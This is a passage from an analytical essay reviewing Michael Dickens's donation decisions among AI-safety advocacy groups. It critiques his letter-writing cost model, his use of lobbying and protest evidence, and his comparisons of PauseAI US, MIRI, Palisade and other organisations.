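| Michigan | 17,000 | $440,000 | $130,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
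| California | not given | $3.1 million | $930,000 | $220,000 to $27 million |
| Congress | 2.2 million | $58 million | $17 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The means are lower than the medians because Dickens averaged outcomes changed per dollar and then took the reciprocal, which gives more weight to the possibility that letters work very well. He thought the mean was the right figure in principle but felt uneasy that greater uncertainty made letters look better. His post mixes the two. His statement that 19,000 messages have a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress is based on the mean of 1.9 million messages, while the median would require 22,000.

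Dividing $58 million by 2.2 million messages gives about $26 per message. Using the means instead gives about $9. Both figures are the value of the letter-writers' time, which no donor pays for. Dickens writes that a form letter takes about two minutes and saves roughly 90% of the time, so a personal letter takes about 20 minutes. At $26 per letter, the writers' time is worth nearly $80 an hour, which fits his assumption that they, like his readers, have above-average incomes.

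A donor to PauseAI US pays for the staff and software that persuade people to write, not for the time volunteers spend writing. If a donated dollar produced as many messages as a dollar's worth of volunteers' time, Dickens's $40,000 would have a 0.07% to 0.24% chance of changing one vote in Congress. But a donated dollar might produce ten times as many messages, or a tenth as many. Dickens does not estimate this ratio, although it may be the most important number for deciding whether to donate.

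The scaling from Michigan to Congress also seems inconsistent. The United States has about 34 times Michigan's population, and doubling that gives 68, but the published figures for Congress are about 130 times those for Michigan. Dickens may have used a smaller state as his baseline. The California figure also suggests this, since it is seven times Michigan's although California has only four times as many people. Multiplying Michigan's $440,000 by 68 gives almost exactly $30 million. That may explain why Dickens asks whether he would pay $58 million for a federal law, then writes that he would rather spend $30 million on it than on more alignment research. If the lower number is left over from an earlier version, the difference is only a factor of two, which is small compared with the range of $4 million to $500 million.

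### How far the trials stretch

The larger uncertainty is whether the results of two trials, each on one bill, apply to Congress. A New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents, and the legislators in that trial received an average of three emails. A member of the US House represents about three quarters of a million people. Dickens estimates that each member of Congress now receives perhaps 3,000 messages a week. Spread over all 535 members, 19,000 messages would be about 36 each, which an office could easily miss. But in one survey of congressional staff, about 70% of offices reported that fewer than 50 personal messages could lead an undecided member to consider a request, though staff have an obvious reason to say that they listen to constituents.

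Bergan warned that the effects would presumably be smaller on more publicised and polarising issues. Few people were following the anti-bullying bill, and the parties had no settled positions on it. AI safety was arguably similar in 2025, so the trials are more relevant to it than to abortion or gun control. But campaigners who want a global ban also want AI to become a leading public issue, and if they succeed, each letter will probably have less effect.

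Dickens assumes that every message is personal, but he thinks the New Hampshire emails were probably form letters. His estimate therefore combines the effect of a form letter with the time it takes to write a personal one, so it may overstate how much time campaigns require. Congressional staff say they give form letters less weight than personal ones, so a form letter that takes two minutes to send may not have the same effect in Washington as in New Hampshire. Dickens recommends that anyone who has the time write a personal letter.

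His model also estimates only the chance of changing the result once legislators vote on a bill, and most bills in Congress never reach a vote. One that does must win a majority in both chambers and usually needs the president's signature. The $58 million figure is therefore at best the cost of changing the result of one vote, though Dickens writes as if it were the cost of passing a law. Letters may also persuade a committee to take up a bill or a member to sponsor one, but neither trial measured that.

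### Lobbyists and candidates

Dickens did not claim that letters were the best political method. Someone who had tried both letters and professional lobbying told him that lobbying works better under certain conditions. But the experimental evidence he found suggests otherwise. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) ran four field experiments in two state legislatures and found that contact from lobbyists had no significant effect on legislators' policy positions. Dickens summarises their work in *Writing Your Representatives*.

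He gave the lobbying results limited weight because the experiments involved only three lobbyists, who met each legislator once or twice, while lobbyists are supposed to gain influence through long relationships. That objection is reasonable, but the messaging trials are also small, and he built a model on them. He is more cautious in what he writes than the model suggests, calling the evidence for letters weak and saying he doesn't know what to believe about lobbying. At the least, the lobbying results show that a sensible way of influencing legislators can fail when tested.

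Dickens also looked at paying for elections. In October 2025 Eric Neyman had estimated what donations could do for Alex Bores's congressional campaign. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary would almost certainly take the seat. Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the estimate and agreed with its structure. Neyman assumed that:

- 90,000 people would vote, and changing one vote would cost $300;
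- early money was worth twice as much as later money, with 10% lost because opponents would raise more in response;
- the winning margin could be anything from zero to 30 points;
- Bores had a two-in-three chance of finishing in the top two, and an even chance of being the one behind.

One percentage point of the vote is 900 votes, which would cost $270,000 at $300 each. Halving that for early money, then allowing for the opponents, gives about $150,000. A one-point gain would make Bores the winner only if he would otherwise finish second by less than a point, and the chance of that is about 1 in 90. On these assumptions, the expected cost of winning him the seat is about $13.5 million.

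Dickens's 50% interval for the cost of shifting the vote by one point was $36,000 to $380,000, compared with the $49,000 to $210,000 he inferred from Neyman's figures. His central estimate was close to Neyman's, but he was much less sure of it, mainly because he allowed the cost of a vote to vary tenfold. The election result could hardly show which estimate was better, since a donation of $150,000 would have changed Bores's chance of winning by only about one percentage point.

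Dickens pointed out that this model estimates the cost of a seat, while he wants the cost of preventing extinction. To estimate that, he would have to know how one member affects which laws Congress passes and how much those laws reduce the risk. The letter-writing model doesn't estimate the cost of preventing extinction either. The laws he imagines getting passed for $58 million are federal versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the safety laws that Scott Wiener and Bores sponsored in California and New York. In his donation post, he calls those bills "far too weak to prevent extinction". He would rather spend the money on such a law than on alignment research, but he did not estimate what the research would achieve. His earlier model comparing research with policy has no figure for what a particular law would do.

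### The two bills

PauseAI US had organised letters on two federal proposals by the time Dickens chose it again. In May 2025 it asked supporters to oppose a 10-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which House Republicans had put into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

The letter-writers got what they wanted, but their letters very probably didn't decide the vote. In Dickens's model, messages matter when a small shift would change the outcome, and the margin was much too wide for that. Letters could have mattered earlier, while senators were still deciding whether to defend the moratorium. But by then state attorneys general and Republican governors were also lobbying against it, and there is no comparison group of senators who received no letters.

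The other campaign supported the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme. PauseAI US was still asking people to write in favour of it in November 2025, so Dickens had no result to judge the campaign by when he planned his gift.

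## How did he choose between organisations?

Dickens had to judge particular organisations, most of them small, from their public writing and whatever they told him by email, because studies of protests and letters could not show him which group to fund for this work.

### What he looked for

In 2024 Dickens named four criteria: a group should work to persuade policymakers, put extinction risk ahead of lesser AI concerns, focus on American policy and need money. Of the groups he reviewed, only the Center for AI Policy, Palisade and PauseAI US met all four. He did not treat the criteria as strict requirements, since his first and fifth choices that year did not meet them all. In both his 2024 and 2025 posts, he wants a group to say openly that preventing extinction is its priority. He wrote in 2025 that people in AI safety have a history of appearing to put extinction risk first and then doing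 work that is unrelated to it or makes it worse. He blames them only for harm they could have predicted. He thinks MIRI's warnings helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI, which may turn out to be the worst thing that ever happened, but that MIRI could not have predicted this.

He also avoids groups that collect influence now to use later. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government offices and think tanks, did badly on both counts in 2024. Dickens looked at six pieces of AI work the institute had highlighted. He judged three marginally useful for reducing extinction risk, one irrelevant and two probably harmful, including an article arguing against worrying about extinction at all. He thought there was a 55% chance that the world would be better off without the institute.

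A group's work must also be visible enough for an outsider to assess. Dickens admitted that this is a little unfair, because time spent describing work is time not spent doing it, and he had no solution. The group must also need the money. He approved of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the institute already had a $400 million endowment. He also preferred groups that large funders avoid, since a small donor can make more difference there.

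### Why he did the reviews himself

Dickens would rather have left the decision to an expert grantmaker, but in 2024 he found that most grantmakers concentrated on technical research. Manifund let six people give away money on its behalf, but three were current or former employees of AI companies, and he did not trust their judgement. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, did have up-to-date recommendations on AI policy, but the seven groups it recommended included the three he liked least.

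His own reviews made him more confident than he had expected. He could not see what groups told policymakers in private, but he could read their reports, and he reasoned that a group that writes poor reports probably does poor private work too. His critics attacked this reasoning, which was a guess because writing reports and talking to policymakers are different skills.

He trusts the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) more than any other grantmaker, though he gives little reason beyond generally liking its grants. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports that twelve recommenders advised one funder, Jaan Tallinn, on distributing about $35 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) lists 89 recommended organisations and classifies 86% of the money as AI funding.

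Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and has also invested in Anthropic, so the grantmaker Dickens trusts most has the kind of tie to AI companies that put him off Manifund's grantmakers. In the comments on a fundraising appeal by PauseAI US (2024), one person said Tallinn lets others choose the grants because of this conflict of interest, and another doubted that this was his reason. Whatever the reason, he leaves the choice mostly to others, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

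### The tax-deductible contenders

Dickens came to think more highly of **MIRI** in 2025. It published a book on the danger of superintelligence, and he thought the launch went better than about three quarters of the outcomes he would have predicted. For 2026 it planned to keep promoting the book, talk to policymakers, and enlarge the team that studies how a global ban could work. Dickens generally prefers advocacy to policy research, but he likes MIRI's research more than anyone else's. He says MIRI tries to work out which policies would prevent extinction and what has to happen first, while most groups look for something new to publish.

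He also gave MIRI a "stable preference bonus". He had ranked it second in 2015 and made it a finalist in 2024, so he expected to go on liking it, whereas he might change his mind about the others. The bonus is a sensible guard against passing enthusiasms, but his steady preference is evidence about Dickens more than about MIRI. In 2015 MIRI did technical research, an approach he has since given up on, but he has trusted the people who run it for all ten years.

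**Palisade Research** remained one of his favourites, for the same reasons as before. It did not answer his emails about its finances, so he relied on SFF, which had funded it and listed it among the groups that could use more money. He has friends there, and in 2024 he marked it down a little to correct for that.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was also matching donations to both groups, up to $1.3 million for MIRI and $900,000 for Palisade. Matching pledges were new that year, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). If the match was one-for-one and SFF would otherwise have kept the money, a $40,000 donation to MIRI would have brought it $80,000. In that case, giving to PauseAI US without a match makes sense only if a dollar there does at least twice as much good as a dollar to MIRI. Dickens mentioned the matches but did not explain why they didn't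 change his choice.

**Existential Risk Observatory** writes about AI risk for the press and proposes policies. In 2024 Dickens rated it lower because it is based in the Netherlands, where policy has little influence on AI. A year later he decided that he had given too little weight to its articles in international media. He still left it out of his top group because media work is not his favourite approach.

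**The AI Safety and Governance Fund** was no longer Dickens's first choice. He had liked its plan to test messages about AI risk because he expected it to produce a lot of data for little money. The fund had since built a chatbot that discusses AI risk and provides material for further tests. Dickens was optimistic about this, but he was unsure how well message testing would work on a larger scale and did not donate more.

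### Why PauseAI US came first

He gave three reasons for choosing PauseAI US. He thought somebody should organise protests, and the only other American group doing so was Stop AI, which blocks entrances and traffic and whose reasoning he found weak. He also thought somebody should run letter campaigns for and against particular bills, and only PauseAI US was doing so. Finally, PauseAI US was small, with little funding and no support from grantmakers.

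Protests are not necessarily the best thing to fund. Dickens prefers political advocacy in the abstract, and protests were not among the four favourite ideas in his Rethink Priorities report. But most information about whether lobbying works comes from lobbyists, whom he does not trust to assess their own work, and some of that work requires a degree of scheming that makes it even harder to judge. He could imagine lobbying that would be better than protests, but he could not tell whether any real lobbying group was doing it.

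PauseAI US also employs a full-time lobbyist, Felix De Simone. He is less experienced than some of his rivals, but Dickens knew that he talked plainly to Congress about extinction. In late 2024 De Simone reported under the PauseAI US appeal that he had met with 16 congressional offices since August. Many had not heard of the risk of losing control of AI, and a few were open to a pause. Dickens also found the group's early political successes hard to evaluate.

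His preference for work he can assess strongly influenced his choice. It favours protests because anyone can see that they took place and because he had studied the research on them. Neither reason shows what these particular protests achieved.

His third reason was too strong, because PauseAI US did have some institutional support. By November 2024 it had already received several of SFF's speculation grants, which are early awards made before the main round. It then got nothing in the main round and had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Around the end of 2025, its director, Elmore, wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that its "many funders" included SFF and the Future of Life Institute, and she denied that the group had particular trouble raising money. It did lack support from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, which had turned her down in 2023.

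PauseAI US may lack funding because large funders avoid protests out of caution, which would leave good opportunities for small donors, or because they looked closely at the group and decided against it. A commenter on the 2024 appeal raised the second possibility and asked what SFF had said, but the group had not yet received its feedback. Dickens trusts SFF more than any other grantmaker. Its decision to give nothing in the 2024 main round should therefore have counted somewhat against PauseAI US, but he treats the group's lack of funding almost entirely as a point in its favour.

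### The options he left undecided

His non-deductible list has no verdicts. ControlAI was his tentative favourite.

| Option | What attracted him | What he still wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | The most transparent and the most focused on extinction; the only 501(c)(4) he knew of that wanted a pause; won support from British politicians | No particular question in 2025; the year before, he was unsure how much its campaigns had achieved |
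| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Its political action committee, which funds election campaigns, depends on small donors because the law caps gifts | How its work compares with letter campaigns, whether he shares its aims, and how far its secrecy should worry him |
| AI Policy Network | Lobbies Congress for safety rules and takes misalignment seriously | What it actually does, and whether its warnings about a rival nation getting ahead encourage an arms race |
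| Encode | Co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 | What its local chapters do |
| Alex Bores and Scott Wiener | Bills need sponsors in Congress, and both men had sponsored successful state laws | How useful weak laws are, whether either would sponsor stronger ones, and how supporting them could go wrong |

The questions about the two candidates are harder to answer than the rest. Encode could explain by email what its chapters do, but nobody can know whether a new member of Congress will sponsor a stronger law than the last one.

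### The protest against OpenAI and the Pentagon

The harshest criticism of PauseAI US came from Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund, Dickens's first choice in 2024. In a comment on Dickens's 2024 post, Samin wrote that PauseAI US was probably doing more harm than good. He urged Dickens to choose PauseAI Global if he had to fund one of the two, and urged everyone else to fund neither.

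His main evidence was a protest outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024. PauseAI US had planned a general protest, but in January OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and *TIME* reported that the Pentagon would become a client. The organisers then added a demand that OpenAI end that relationship.

Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, objected that the announcement did not describe the work. OpenAI was helping a Pentagon research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent veteran suicides. OpenAI still banned the use of its services to develop weapons. He added that the old policy covered only the public service and would not have stopped OpenAI from signing a separate military contract. Three protesters he spoke to the next day were surprised to learn this.

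Elmore emphasised different points in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*. She had mistakenly written that OpenAI changed its charter, its founding statement of purpose, when it had changed only its usage policy. She spent hours tracking down the error, added a note to the corrected text and told the protesters' group chat. She called the mistake serious but honest, and denied any deceit. She also said that PauseAI US did not answer to the effective altruism community and would not seek its approval for protests.

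This did not answer Samin's main complaint, since he accepted that the charter error was honest. Another commenter, Jason, thought an ordinary reader would find even the corrected text significantly misleading, but took no position on whether anyone meant to deceive. Elmore replied that she had been too close to the subject to realise people would assume the work involved weapons. She later said she would have removed the language implying that OpenAI was hypocritical.

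Samin went further and accused Elmore of threatening him to stop him from publishing, and of lying about their conversations. She wrote that she had told him he could post his criticism. A commenter thought the two had probably misunderstood each other.

Dickens had read the exchange before he made his choice. He said that intentional deception would have nearly ruled the group out, but he saw none here, and one misleading protest lowered his opinion of the group only a little. His opinion of Samin's work also fell slightly, because he thought Samin had explained himself badly. He admitted that he still found the affair unclear and that this troubled him.

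Samin was competing for the same donations, but he recommended MIRI as the default choice and told readers to think somewhat less of his own fund because SFF had given it only a speculation grant. On the evidence, the protest misled people, though Elmore probably did not intend it to. That is still a real fault in a group whose main product is public messages, and Dickens does not return to it in the 2025 post.

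### Open Philanthropy's money as a bad sign

Dickens wrote in 2024 that, as a rule of thumb, he did not want to fund anything Open Philanthropy had funded. He was 80% confident that the grantmaker had bad judgement on AI policy. He thought it favoured respectable groups that played down extinction, and that it would not support anyone working against AI companies.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called it bizarre to count Open Philanthropy's approval against a group, since even a funder with poor judgement is sometimes right. He thought a donor might reasonably ignore Open Philanthropy's opinion, or assume that the groups it funds need less help.

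Dickens replied that the rule was about strategy. If Open Philanthropy avoided the approaches he thought most effective, a grant from it was weak to moderate evidence that a group used some other approach. He added that the rule had hardly mattered because he had looked at what each group did. Nanda still disagreed with the premises but accepted that the position followed from them.

The next day Alex Lawsen mentioned that Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to Palisade, and that he had investigated the grant himself. Palisade was in Dickens's top five because it warned policymakers about extinction. This was the sort of grant that Dickens had said Open Philanthropy seemed unwilling to make, though one grant doesn't refute a claim about a funder's general habits. Dickens kept Palisade among his favourites, which was consistent with his answer to Nanda and means the rule had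 little effect on his choice.

### Private work and unchecked drafts

Several readers objected that Dickens was judging policy groups by the least important part of their work. Dickens had called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's reports mostly empty, but Zach Stein-Perlman thought the group did most of its good in private. Another reader, Camille, argued that officials often use deliberately bland language, so a report that looks empty to outsiders may still carry a message for its intended audience.

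Dickens answered that a group with weak public work was asking him to trust that its private work was better, when all the evidence he had suggested otherwise. Jason instead defended him by arguing that small donors cannot take account of work they cannot see, and that large funders, who can see more, can make up the difference. This is a good defence of Dickens's decision about his own money, but a weaker defence of a public ranking, which may lead other people to think that a discreet group is a bad one.

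A commenter, Abby Babby, said that Dickens should have sent each group its section to check before he published. Dickens had considered this but decided against it because writing to 28 groups might have delayed the post into the next year, he feared that talking to them would make him too polite, and they could reply in the comments. Larks, who used to publish similar reviews, said that a spreadsheet and a template email had made the job manageable. Abby Babby added that many people who read the first version would never see a correction.

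The decision led to two errors. Dickens believed that MIRI did not talk to policymakers, which was partly why he ranked it fifth. In fact, Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, had just spent a week in Washington, his third such trip that year, mostly meeting policymakers. Dickens also wrote that the Centre for the Governance of AI focused mainly on technical alignment research. Two commenters questioned this, and one of them, Erich Grunewald, said it was definitely wrong. Dickens conceded that he had probably been confused, but did not investigate because the answer would not affect his donations.

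Neither error changed where his money went. But both concerned well-known groups with staff or friends on the Forum, and a mistake about an obscure group could easily have gone unnoticed. The 2025 post needed two corrections in its first week. By then he was discussing only a handful of contenders, so checking drafts would have taken much less time than before.

### What became of the organisations

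The Center for AI Policy, which Dickens ranked third in 2024, had closed by the time he chose again. *AI Policy Weekly #77*, its newsletter, describes staff finishing a cost estimate for its model legislation in their "last normal week". Hiring mistakes and a lack of money both contributed to the closure. Dickens had ranked it just above Palisade partly because he expected its blunt message to put off institutional funders. He was right, and the closure shows a danger in looking for neglected groups, since the ones that most need a small donor are also the most likely to fail. His $40,000 would have covered 2.5% of the $1.6 million it wanted for 2025.

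The wider PauseAI movement has also had money trouble. A commenter on its 2026 appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, asked how PauseAI would tell volunteers that it had funds only until October.

PauseAI US, which is legally separate, was growing. In 2024 it budgeted $150,000 for the first half of 2025, and a single donor gave it $90,000. By the time of *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, it had three staff and an annual budget of $440,000, and wanted to raise $1 million in 2026. Dickens's planned gift was about 9% of the annual budget. In the same post, Elmore wrote that answering demanding questions from effective altruists was no longer worth her time. Dickens puts a lot of weight on being able to assess a group from outside, so he may find PauseAI US harder to assess in future.

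PauseAI has also had to answer for other people's actions. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that both groups faced questions after somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Elmore says that she expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. The similar names still cause confusion, and one commenter on her post withdrew a complaint about PauseAI after learning that Stop AI was responsible. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), a participant's account of a gathering of PauseAI supporters, describes a well-organised protest that built solidarity but drew limited outside attention.

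Dickens's claim that only PauseAI US ran letter campaigns on bills was narrow. In 2025 MIRI and ControlAI already had web pages to help people contact their representatives, but had not used them for particular legislation. Either could easily start, so a donor who relies on this reason would need to check each year whether it still holds.

The campaigns have been modest. By May 2026, according to its fundraising page, PauseAI US had held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. Those messages are about 0.25% of the number needed to change one vote in Congress under Dickens's model. His model left out the cost of prompting a message, but the total allows a rough guess. If a tenth of one year's $440,000 budget paid for all 5,000, each cost nearly $9, and if half did, each cost $44. The higher figure is more than his model's estimate of what the letter-writer's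 own time is worth.
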